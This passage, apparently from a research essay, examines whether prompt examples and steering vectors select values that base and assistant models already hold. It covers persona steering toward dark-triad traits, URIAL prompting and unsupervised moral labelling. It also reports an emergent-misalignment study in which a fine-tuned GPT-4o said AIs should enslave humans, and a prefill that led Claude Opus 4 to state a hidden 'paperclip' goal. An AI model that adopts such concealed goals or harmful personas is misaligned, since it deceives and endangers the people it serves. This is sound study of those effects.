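In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to get a vector for that role. Just 4 to 19 directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation among these vectors. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants, and the order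 of the roles along it was nearly the same in all three models. The models' default assistant persona was close to the consultant end.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Pushing models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that had developed it, but with a moderate push it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing models towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful replies when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. The axis doesn't measure goodness, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant even though the demon gives more harmful replies.

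Lu and colleagues then applied the axis to the base versions of two models, using openings such as "My job is to" for the models to complete. When they pushed the models towards the assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. They conclude that the assistant is based mainly on helpful human characters and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

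### Whether moving along a direction is selecting

These results make a good case that in-context examples select traits the model already has. Pretraining produced directions for cruelty, rudeness and professional helpfulness. If examples work by moving activations along these directions, they determine how much of each trait the model shows but not what the trait involves, which the weights determine.

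However, any change in a hidden state is a movement in some direction, so the finding supports selection only if the direction existed beforehand and accounts for most of the examples' effect. There is decent evidence that it existed, at least for familiar traits, but how much of the effect it accounts for is less clear. Lu and colleagues found that, in the three models they studied, the directions that separate roles explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary assistant replies. They suggest that the rest reflects the content and wording of the replies, which is plausible, but it could also include something the model had learned from its prompt. Researchers could check by leaving the examples in place, removing the movement along the trait's direction, and measuring how much of the new behaviour remains.

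Existing directions can also combine in new proportions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes work that extracted ten vectors, two for each of the Big Five personality traits, and mixed them by addition and subtraction. Some of the possible mixtures may match no character in the training text. Todd and colleagues tried something similar with tasks. They wanted a vector that would make GPT-J give the capital of the last country in a list, and calculated it as

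last capital = copy last item + first capital − copy first item

This worked 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten ordinary examples of the combined task. But it worked only 6% of the time for translating the last word into French, compared with 45% for ordinary examples. A model that has two values separately may therefore be unable to combine them, at least by addition.

The search methods also favour familiar traits. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the representations a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later, in which case researchers would find mostly reused ones. They call this a streetlight effect. They are writing about what models learn in post-training, but the worry applies at least as much to values that a model picks up from a prompt. To extract a persona vector, researchers need a description of the trait, a model that can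 already act it out, and a judge that can recognise it. Lu and colleagues used another language model to help draw up their list of roles, so a value that existed only in somebody's examples is unlikely to have been on it. The few directions they found describe how familiar characters differ, and may reveal little about what else the model could represent.

Even a familiar trait may not have one fixed direction. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) re-extracted trait vectors while models played various personas, and found that the models represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona. These differences matched differences in how the models behaved when steered. Examples may therefore change what a direction means, as well as how far the model moves along it.

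### The prediction for values

If the vector account is right, a value should be easy to prompt when the model can represent it as one direction, as it probably can for frankness, caution and politeness. A few examples on almost any subject should be enough to prompt such a value, and a developer could replace them with a stored vector.

Conditional values should be harder to capture in one direction. A manager might be blunt with executives and gentle with trainees. If a prompt contained equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, averaging them into one direction would roughly cancel the bluntness and the gentleness. Adding that direction to every reply would make the model moderately tactful with everybody, much as the blended example gave the same answer for "e" and "D". The model could still get this right if it already had a concept of someone who is blunt only with powerful people,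 because one vector could then trigger the whole pattern. It would not have this shortcut if the condition didn't fit any familiar character.

Much of what people want from AI systems is conditional in this way. For example, a model should defer when its overseers want to correct it, but not when a stranger wants help with a fraud. Steering towards deference would make it more compliant with both. Leaving the examples in the prompt should work better, since the model can still use the individual cases, but it may not be enough. Given ten examples, Llama-7B swapped the case of every letter correctly, but it was right only 54% of the time when it had to translate French words into English and English words into French in a single prompt.

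## Dark personality traits induced by up to 128 example answers

Examples in a prompt can push a model towards a character trait, and so can steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations. If both act on the same quantity inside the model, we should be able to work out how many examples have the same effect as a given amount of steering. Bigelow and colleagues tried this with traits that assistants normally deny having. They found a short formula that predicts a model's answers from the number of examples and the strength of the steering.

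### A personality quiz with the answers filled in

Each quiz question asked whether the model would make a given statement, and the only possible answers were yes and no. There were five personas, with 1,000 statements for each. Three represented the "dark triad" traits of psychopathy (callousness), Machiavellianism (manipulating people for gain) and narcissism. The other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona would answer yes to half of its statements and no to the other half, so a model couldn't match it by always answering yes. For example, a psychopath would say yes to the claim that ethics are arbitrary, and a Machiavellian would say no to avoiding harm to others at all costs.

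Each prompt contained up to 128 of these questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. The researchers measured the probability the model gave the persona's answer, averaged over 100 random prompts for each number of examples. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant with 8 billion weights. They combined the examples with steering, at strengths ranging from strongly against the trait to strongly towards it. The steering vector was a difference between average activations, much like Anthropic's persona vectors.

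More examples made the persona's answer more probable, slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all. Steering the model towards the trait produced the same curve with fewer examples, and steering against it meant more examples were needed.

### Prior, evidence and steering in one sum

The formula works with log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the persona's answer. Log odds of 0 mean 50%, and log odds of −4 mean 1.8%. According to Bigelow and colleagues,

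log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The researchers fitted the other four numbers to the model's answers.

The constant b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, so it represents the prior. It is negative for a trait that the assistant denies having.

The last term is the evidence from the examples. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after reading a prompt are the prior log odds plus the log of the ratio between the prompt's probability under the persona and its probability under the opposite persona. The researchers assume that each answer that doesn't fit a character counts against it by the same amount. All the answers in the prompt fit the persona and none fit its opposite, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N.

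Real models gain less from later examples, however. Earlier measurements had shown that a model's surprise at each new example falls as a power of the number it has already read. The researchers therefore let the nth example contribute A·n^(−α). Adding up the contributions of N examples gives about

A/(1−α) · N^(1−α)

and γ stands for A/(1−α). If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so it takes four examples to provide twice as much evidence as one, and nine to provide three times as much.

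The formula measures this slowdown but doesn't explain it. The slowdown is consistent with Bayes' rule, though the rule doesn't require it. An ideal reasoner would discount later answers that were partly redundant, since we learn less about someone's vanity from their fortieth boast than from their first. Models may also give too little weight to older examples, as they did with coin flips.

The steering term a·m is based on the assumption that later layers detect the persona by taking a weighted sum of the activations. If so, adding a fixed vector changes the sum by the same amount, whatever else the activations contain. For example, if the vector is (4, 0) and the weights are (0.25, 1), the sum rises by 1 whether the question is about friendship or taxes. Adding a constant to the log odds has the same effect as changing b, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior.

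### How steering moves the switch from 64 examples to 36

Suppose that γ and α are both 0.5 and b is −4, values invented for convenience. The table shows the probability of the persona's answer when steering adds −1, 0 or +1 to the log odds.

| Examples | Steering of −1 | No steering | Steering of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 12% | 27% |
| 36 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
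| 64 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 100 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 128 | 66% | 84% | 93% |

The curve is S-shaped because a fixed amount of evidence changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%. Going from log odds of −4 to −2 raises the probability by 10 percentage points, from 1.8% to 12%. Going from −1 to +1 raises it by 46 points.

The persona's answer becomes the more probable one when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the switch point:

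N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, this is (4/0.5)², or 64 examples. Steering of +1 lowers it to (3/0.5)², or 36, and steering of −1 raises it to 100. With 16 examples, the unsteered model would still reject the persona seven times out of eight, and a developer who tried only that many might wrongly conclude that examples had little effect.

The slowdown also means that rare characters take many more examples to reach. When every example counted equally, making the honest persona ten thousand times rarer raised the number of examples needed from five to thirteen. With the numbers used here, lowering the odds by the same factor would raise it from 64 to about 700. The Bayesian account's prediction that a rare kind of decency should take only a few more examples than a common one therefore depends on each example adding the same amount of evidence, but in these models later examples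 add less.

### A close fit, mostly between neighbouring settings

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it. The correlation between its predictions and Llama-3.1-8B's answers was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation for the switch points was 0.97. The formula did about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, except that the correlation for Qwen's switch points was 0.91. It also reached 0.98 on Llama-3.1-70B, which started to match the personas after only a few examples. All four models date from 2024.

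The formula matches 725 measurements well with four fitted numbers, but these correlations are less impressive than they look. When fitting it, the researchers left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time but never any of the example counts. The results show that the formula can mostly fill in gaps between strengths, but they don't show that it can predict the effect of 128 examples from the effect of 16.

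They also fitted the formula to averages over 100 prompts. If each prompt flipped the model abruptly, but at a different point, the average would still form a smooth curve, so averaging alone could produce the gradual change in belief.

The formula fails when the steering is too strong. The answers drift towards 50%, even after many examples, as if the model were guessing. The researchers think this is because activations represent a trait in a simple way only within a limited range. Steering also worked in only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. Either that model represents traits differently, or the vector was poor, or the model barely represented the trait. For traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

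The assumption that each trait has its own separate direction is also weak. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how models' beliefs change as they read fiction, found that steering towards sadness also affected anger, an effect it calls entanglement. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism probably overlap at least as much, so steering with a vector for one may well raise the other.

### Whether steering changes a prior

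The steering term has some theoretical support. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of a network, steering multiplies each possible next word's probability by an exponential factor, which amounts to a constant shift in log odds.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested the base model Gemma-3-4B with a fixed vector built to favour correct answers. The vector favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. A prior shifted towards correctness should have helped the correct answer even when it started out less probable.

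However, this can't fully explain the results for the dark personas. Steering towards the persona made its answer more probable, even though the model usually rejected that answer without examples. A vector that only strengthened the leading answer would have made the persona's answer less probable.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, also tested how long a steered belief lasts. They gave models records of coin tosses and steered them towards expecting more heads or fewer. A vector applied throughout acts like the constant in the formula, and further evidence doesn't remove it. But when the researchers added the vector only once, at the end of the record, sixteen new tosses mostly erased its effect in two models with 8 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of the added belief, but 42% of a belief based on real tosses. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept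 40% of the added belief and 29% of the real one.

Li and colleagues suggest that models recompute the amount of evidence for a belief from the text each time instead of storing it. If so, a belief that the text doesn't support has nothing to sustain it in the smaller models. If personas work the same way, "change of prior" describes steering well only while the vector is being applied. A character set by examples would last longer, because the examples stay in the prompt.

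### What post-training does to the prior

If the formula is right, post-training could make an assistant reject cruel characters just by lowering b, without removing what the model knows about them. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had already tested this idea, using a formula derived directly from Bayes' rule. The predicted probability of the next example's answer, after n examples, is

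[ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors on the demonstrated persona and on the alternative, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that each persona would give that answer. K measures efficiency. If K is 0.1, ten examples count as one. K discounts every example equally, whereas in the later formula each new example counts for less than the one before.

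Arora and colleagues fitted this law to Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, using the same dark-triad statements. Post-training had lowered the prior on all three traits, but with enough examples the posterior still approached certainty. They took this as evidence that post-training changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of each character.

The paper's fitted values suggest that post-training changed more than the prior. Before post-training, once the model had settled on a character, it gave that character's answers fitted probabilities between 0.53 and 0.63, barely better than a coin toss. Afterwards, these probabilities were between 0.98 and 1. The fitted efficiency fell by more than half for each trait. These values can partly compensate for each other in the fitting, so none of them is reliable on its own. Post-training seems to have made the dark characters less probable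 at the outset but also made the model much better at answering a quiz in character.

Results were similarly mixed for small networks trained on GINC, the artificial dataset with five concepts. The researchers trained these networks further on documents from just one concept. A modest amount of this training shifted the prior strongly towards that concept, though larger networks needed more. With enough training, the networks also became worse at predicting text from the other four concepts. A different method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, worsened their predictions for all five concepts, including the preferred one. So post-training can affect a model's knowledge of a character as well as its prior, depending on the method and the amount.

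On the dark-triad statements, the Bayesian law's typical error for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B was between 1.5% and 2.4% of the average probability, while three ordinary curves with no Bayesian interpretation had errors between 1.1% and 2.1%. On GINC, the Bayesian law predicted the remaining points best when the researchers fitted all four curves to the first 5% of the points, but this advantage had mostly disappeared when they used half of them. Arora and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference is compatible with how models behave, but they "do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners".

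### Why the curve can't separate locating from learning

Bigelow and colleagues chose traits that models rarely show but that a capable model could follow, and for which they expected it to get close to 100% within 128 examples. This made sense for studying the shape of the curve, since a trait that never took hold would have had no switch point. But it also made the experiment very unlikely to find a trait the model couldn't express, since all five personas were probably within the model's support from the start. The statements also came from a collection of model-written tests, so language models could evidently already describe such people.

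The same curve fits a task that looks more like learning. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically switched, and the formula predicted the model's answers with a correlation of 0.96. Training by an inner gradient-descent process could equally produce the curve that Bigelow and colleagues attribute to accumulated evidence. If a small inner model started with a score of −4 for the persona, and each example raised the score by a little less than the one before, the curve would be identical.

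The speed of the change is a little more informative. When Llama-3.1-70B matched a persona after a few example yes/no answers, nearly all of the persona's content must have come from the model's weights. This is good evidence that the examples locate values the model already has, although it doesn't depend on the formula.

The reverse inference is unreliable. The model needed far more examples for the switched labels than for the personas, even though there was very little to learn, since three labels can be assigned in only six ways. This may be because the switched labels contradicted what the model expected.

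The curve can't show whether the examples taught the model new traits or located existing ones, but examining the model's activations can help. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small networks that could both retrieve familiar tasks and learn new ones. The two abilities depended on directions in the activations that were nearly at right angles to each other. When the researchers disrupted the directions for familiar tasks, the networks lost at least 84% of the prompt's benefit on those tasks, but no more than 13% on new ones. Disrupting the other directions removed at least 85% of the benefit on new tasks and no more than 4% on familiar ones.

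Yan and colleagues then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements by one of three personas and expressed its activations as a mixture of three vectors, one for each persona. The weight on the correct persona rose from a third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. By then, the three vectors accounted for about 85% of the variation in the activations. This looks like retrieval, but a persona the model had just learned from its prompt might have given a similar result, because the vectors came from other statements by the same personas. They also only observed the large model, without disrupting anything in it.

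*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers a related hint. When a model isn't expecting a character other than the assistant, it at first assigns low probability to text in that character's voice, but the probability rises as the text goes on. The paper suggests a Bayesian interpretation, in which the model gradually shifts from the assistant towards the other character, but calls this interpretation speculative.

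### What a yes/no quiz leaves out

The quiz has only one kind of situation, so it is a weak test of a model's values. Even with balanced yes and no answers, a model could score high on the dark triad by working out how a decent person would answer and giving the opposite answer. A model that had learned only to do this might still write a kind letter to a grieving friend.

One way to check would be to give the model a narcissist's answers and then test it on statements about whether life has meaning. Narcissists aren't necessarily nihilists, so a model that had taken on narcissism in particular should change its answers to these statements much less than one that was inverting all its answers. A better test would be to ask the model to write a reference for a talented colleague instead, because a narcissist would find it hard to keep the letter focused on the colleague.

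A model's self-description can also fail to match its behaviour, even in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Bigelow and colleagues used most. Li and colleagues showed it records of 64 coin tosses with different shares of heads. When it continued a record, its predictions followed the share of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. When they asked it how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the slope was 0.02, so the record had almost no effect on its answer.

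## Turning a base model into an assistant with a few example dialogues

Yes/no answers reveal little about how a model would treat someone who asked it for help. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Askell, Bai and colleagues used whole conversations instead in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Two of the researchers wrote fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an AI assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. With these in the prompt, a base model answered new requests as that assistant would.

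The researchers also wrote roughly 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply, and measured how often models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters favoured the better one. The prompt raised the scores, especially for larger models. On a separate test, larger base models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but adding it reversed this trend.

The assistant never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation in the fourteen example conversations. The prompted models still did better on the questions about harmlessness, and often avoided harmful behaviour when people talked to them. This is good evidence that the examples locate values the model already has, because they contained no refusals to copy. Someone who is courteous and careful in fourteen conversations probably also won't help build a bomb, and the model had to get that connection from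 its weights.

The honesty scores are less convincing. The models did best in that category, but they made things up when people questioned them freely, which the researchers found ironic.

### Three examples in place of tuning

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied how much post-training changes what a model writes. They used replies to 1,000 questions from the tuned chat version of Llama-2-7B. At each token of a reply, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat version had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

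The tokens the base model ranked lower were mostly greetings, transitions and safety language, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember". The base model would usually have chosen the same tokens for facts. In a reply about dogs, these included the answer, "Chihuahua", and the breed's weight and length. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis.

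However, the method makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model predicts each token after seeing the tuned model's preceding words. Even a base model can finish a refusal that already begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot". A 200-token reply would still contain about sixteen tokens that the base model ranked below third, and one of them may determine whether the model helps with a fraud. The word "cannot" expresses a value in reply to a request for poison, though it is a matter of style in a sentence about the weather.

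If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might be able to replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 671-word prompt for this purpose, called URIAL, which consists of a system prompt and three fixed examples. The example answers are friendly and well organised. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

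GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and safety. Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33 without examples and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of its tuned version. Mistral-7B with URIAL also scored higher than its tuned version (4.63 to 4.44), but Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored lower than its own (4.33 to 4.47).

The safety scores are the most relevant to values. Llama-2-70B's score rose from 1.50 to 4.88 with only one example, about renewable energy. But the system prompt also described a harmless and socially responsible assistant, so the increase can't be attributed to the example alone. Llama-2-7B scored only 1.97 for safety with ordinary examples and no system prompt, compared with 1.57 without examples and 4.29 with URIAL. Showing a base model that it should answer questions doesn't seem to be enough to make it decline unsafe ones.

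### What the reply found

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, a test that asks a question and then a follow-up, and scores each answer out of 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
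| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched tuning on first answers for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. Tuning did much better on most of the other models, especially on follow-up questions.

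Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the settings that control how the model chooses each word. With Lin and colleagues' settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on first answers without examples and 6.99 with URIAL.

Scores for first answers rose with up to about 20 or 30 high-quality examples and then stopped rising, although Llama-3.1-8B had room for more than 200. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding many. One well-chosen extra example raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned version's 8.27. Scores for follow-up questions fell as the number of examples grew, probably because every example conversation ended after one answer. Adding a second exchange to URIAL's three examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

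They also ran a version of the scrambling test, which shows more about how the examples work:

| Examples in the prompt (Llama-3.1-8B) | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Answers without their questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Answers matched to the wrong questions | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Correct pairs | 6.95 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone did nearly as well as the full pairs, as we would expect if the examples mainly show what kind of speaker is answering. Mismatched answers did worse than no examples, whereas random labels had done little harm in classification. But a helpful assistant wouldn't answer a question about solar panels with advice on interrogating a suspect, so six such answers are strong evidence that the speaker isn't one. The Bayesian account therefore explains the low scores without assuming that the model learned anything from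 the pairing. It explains less easily why six correct pairs beat six answers alone by 0.83 points, which suggests that the pairing has some value of its own.

### Repetitions on newer base models

These three studies are now history, and the models they tested are long out of date. Later repetitions mostly agree with Zhao and colleagues about quality but give a more favourable picture of safety. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tried URIAL on models released in 2024, using the same kind of test as Lin and colleagues:

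| Base model | Quality: no examples | Quality: URIAL | Quality: tuned | Safety: no examples | Safety: URIAL | Safety: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.53 |

The prompt made the two larger models nearly as safe as tuning did. Llama 3.1 8B still lagged well behind on quality, especially in the depth of its answers. Getting the model to decline harmful requests was apparently easier than getting it to do thorough work. The safety was also less robust than the English results suggest. Llama's safety score with URIAL dropped by 1.24 points when the researchers translated the prompt and questions into Spanish.

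*RIDE* (2025), which also rewrites the style of the examples, reports that base Mistral-7B-v0.1 outperformed its tuned version on three datasets. URIAL had already done well on two models, including this one, so the result adds little evidence about newer models.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a way to measure how superficial an adaptation is. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as

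C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

A prompt counts as part of such a program, and so do training examples and changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, most of the information must already be in the model. On mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs of 151 kilobytes or less could bring recent base models to strong performance on some of the tasks. For comparison, URIAL's text is about four kilobytes. The researchers often needed megabytes or even gigabytes to get the best performance out of a base model, but far shorter programs reached the same level after post-training.

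Pretraining can make a model capable of a behaviour that a short prompt cannot elicit. This may be why the benefit of extra examples levels off. It also means that when a prompt fails to elicit a value, that is weak evidence the model lacks it.

### Moral labels without human judgments

Every prompt so far contained answers that people had written or chosen, so it could have taught the model something. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed this possibility with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a base model labels the examples itself. The method searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

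U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures how well the model predicts the label yᵢ of each claim xᵢ, given all the other claims and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the sum and this count. The table below uses invented probabilities and α = 1.

| Claim | Ordinary morality | Haphazard | All true |
|---|---|---|---|
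| It's polite to quit a job with no notice. | False | True | True |
| It's rude to quit a job with no notice. | True | False | True |
| It's kind to visit a sick friend. | True | False | True |
| It's fine to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. | False | False | True |
| *Probability of each label, given the rest* | *0.9* | *0.5* | *0.95* |
| *Sum of logs* | *−0.42* | *−2.77* | *−0.21* |
| *Contradictions* | *0* | *0* | *1* |
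| *Score* | *−0.42* | *−2.77* | *−1.21* |

Calling everything true is the easiest pattern to predict, but it fails because quitting without notice can't be both polite and rude. Ordinary morality works because the model can predict every label from that single idea.

There are too many possible labellings to check them all, so ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck early on.

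In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions. They used four base models: Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. One test used 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments by crowdworkers. Another used 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS, the benchmark on which random labels had barely reduced GPT-3's performance. The researchers used human judgments only to check the results.

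On Norm Bank, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model. Without ICM, base Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing, and the 70B model scored about 75%. The tuned chat versions beat their base models but, even with many human-labelled examples in the prompt, fell short of ICM. Fine-tuning on human labels did about as well as ICM. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

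The results on ETHICS were more uneven. On commonsense morality, ICM took Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 86% and Mistral from 67% to 96%. On duties and justice, Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 58% to 80%. Gains were smaller on the utilitarian questions, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 52% to 60% and the 70B model from 76% to 82%. Models fine-tuned on human labels beat ICM here, although fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most tasks.

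Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. That may be part of the reason, but their own example is a question about whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant if the little brother giggles or if he then naps without whining. Answering it depends more on guessing a stranger's taste than on moral reasoning.

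### Where bias fell and where it remained

A third test checked whether a model would affirm the same rights for everyone, by combining 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups. The error rate was 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM's labels. Errors fell by more than 60% for groups defined by appearance, continent of origin, race or socioeconomic status. They fell least for groups defined by religion, sexual orientation or gender identity.

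It isn't clear how much of this was bias. Many statements had the form "poor people have the right to own property", which we can read as a claim about current law. A model that rejects such a statement for people in a dictatorship may be describing the law there accurately. All the models made far fewer errors when the statements said "should have" instead of "have". ICM may also lower the error rate for reasons that have little to do with fairness. It labels each statement in view of the others, so once the model has affirmed a right for fifty groups, it will tend to affirm it for the next.

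### How much unsupervised elicitation proves

ICM is the cleanest evidence in these experiments that models already have common moral judgments. People chose the questions and the label format, but the examples contained no human verdicts for the model to learn from. However, ETHICS and most of Norm Bank's sources were public before these models were pretrained, so the models may have seen some of the answers.

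ICM's search for coherent labels may matter less than it seems. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried simpler methods on the datasets from the original ICM study, which covered mathematics, truthfulness, helpfulness and guessing an author's gender. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt achieved 53 to 93% of the improvement that came from many correctly labelled ones. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness data, its accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM with prompts that had no examples or human-labelled ones, but not with random labels, so we can't tell how much the search added. If random labels would have done nearly as well, that would strengthen the case that the examples locate values the model already has, because the model would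 have needed only to see what sort of question it was answering.

A coherent set of labels can also track the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could judge if political statements were factually correct. With nearly every method tried, the model's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Another test mixed solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative opinions. The methods labelled the opinions with about as much confidence as the maths solutions, although the opinions had no agreed answer.

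ETHICS excludes cases on which its annotators, all English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, disagreed. High scores therefore show only that a model can find the majority view where a clear one exists. On a contested question, the same method might produce whichever view is most prominent in the model, stated just as confidently.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method, ICM, should fail. They made up a preference for any poem that mentions the sun, and asked Llama-3-70B to judge pairs of poems without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing. The preference is very simple, but it isn't what people usually mean by a good poem, so nothing led the model to judge by it. A value that hardly anyone holds would pose the same problem, and people would have to supply examples of it.

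### What a few dialogues can't settle

Helpfulness, caution and ordinary moral judgment seem to be available in base models, since researchers can elicit them with a few pages of dialogue, or without any human verdicts. Other things people want from an assistant may not be. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good training demonstrations may transmit behaviour that a model wouldn't have produced on its own. This could explain some of the gap between prompted and tuned models.

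Askell and colleagues worried that a prompt might only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text. They wanted an assistant to be honest about its own abilities, whereas a model imitating a humble expert might imply that it can book a flight. People who offer to book flights usually can, but a model that imitated them would misstate its own abilities, because even honest human writing doesn't describe what that particular model can do.

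The newer results also have an explanation that hardly applied in 2021. Web text now contains many conversations with ChatGPT and its successors, so a recent base model may already have learned the assistant as a character. Three polite answers would then be enough to locate that character, but it would include whatever earlier developers had put into it by tuning. The fourteen conversations are better evidence in this respect than the more recent experiments. The finding that the assistant in base models resembles therapists and consultants is also better evidence, although models trained without modern text would provide a more direct test.

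The same web text also describes assistants that nobody would want. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this. Half a sentence was enough to make the model write as the paperclip-making AI, a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

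## Eight harmful answers that change replies to unrelated questions

Bad examples about one subject can make a model behave badly on many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they first found it in fine-tuned models. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When someone asked for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

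The same insecure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. A training method called inoculation prompting relies on this. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the model perceives behind the assistant's answers. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes one on request is only being helpful.

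### The same answers as examples and as documents

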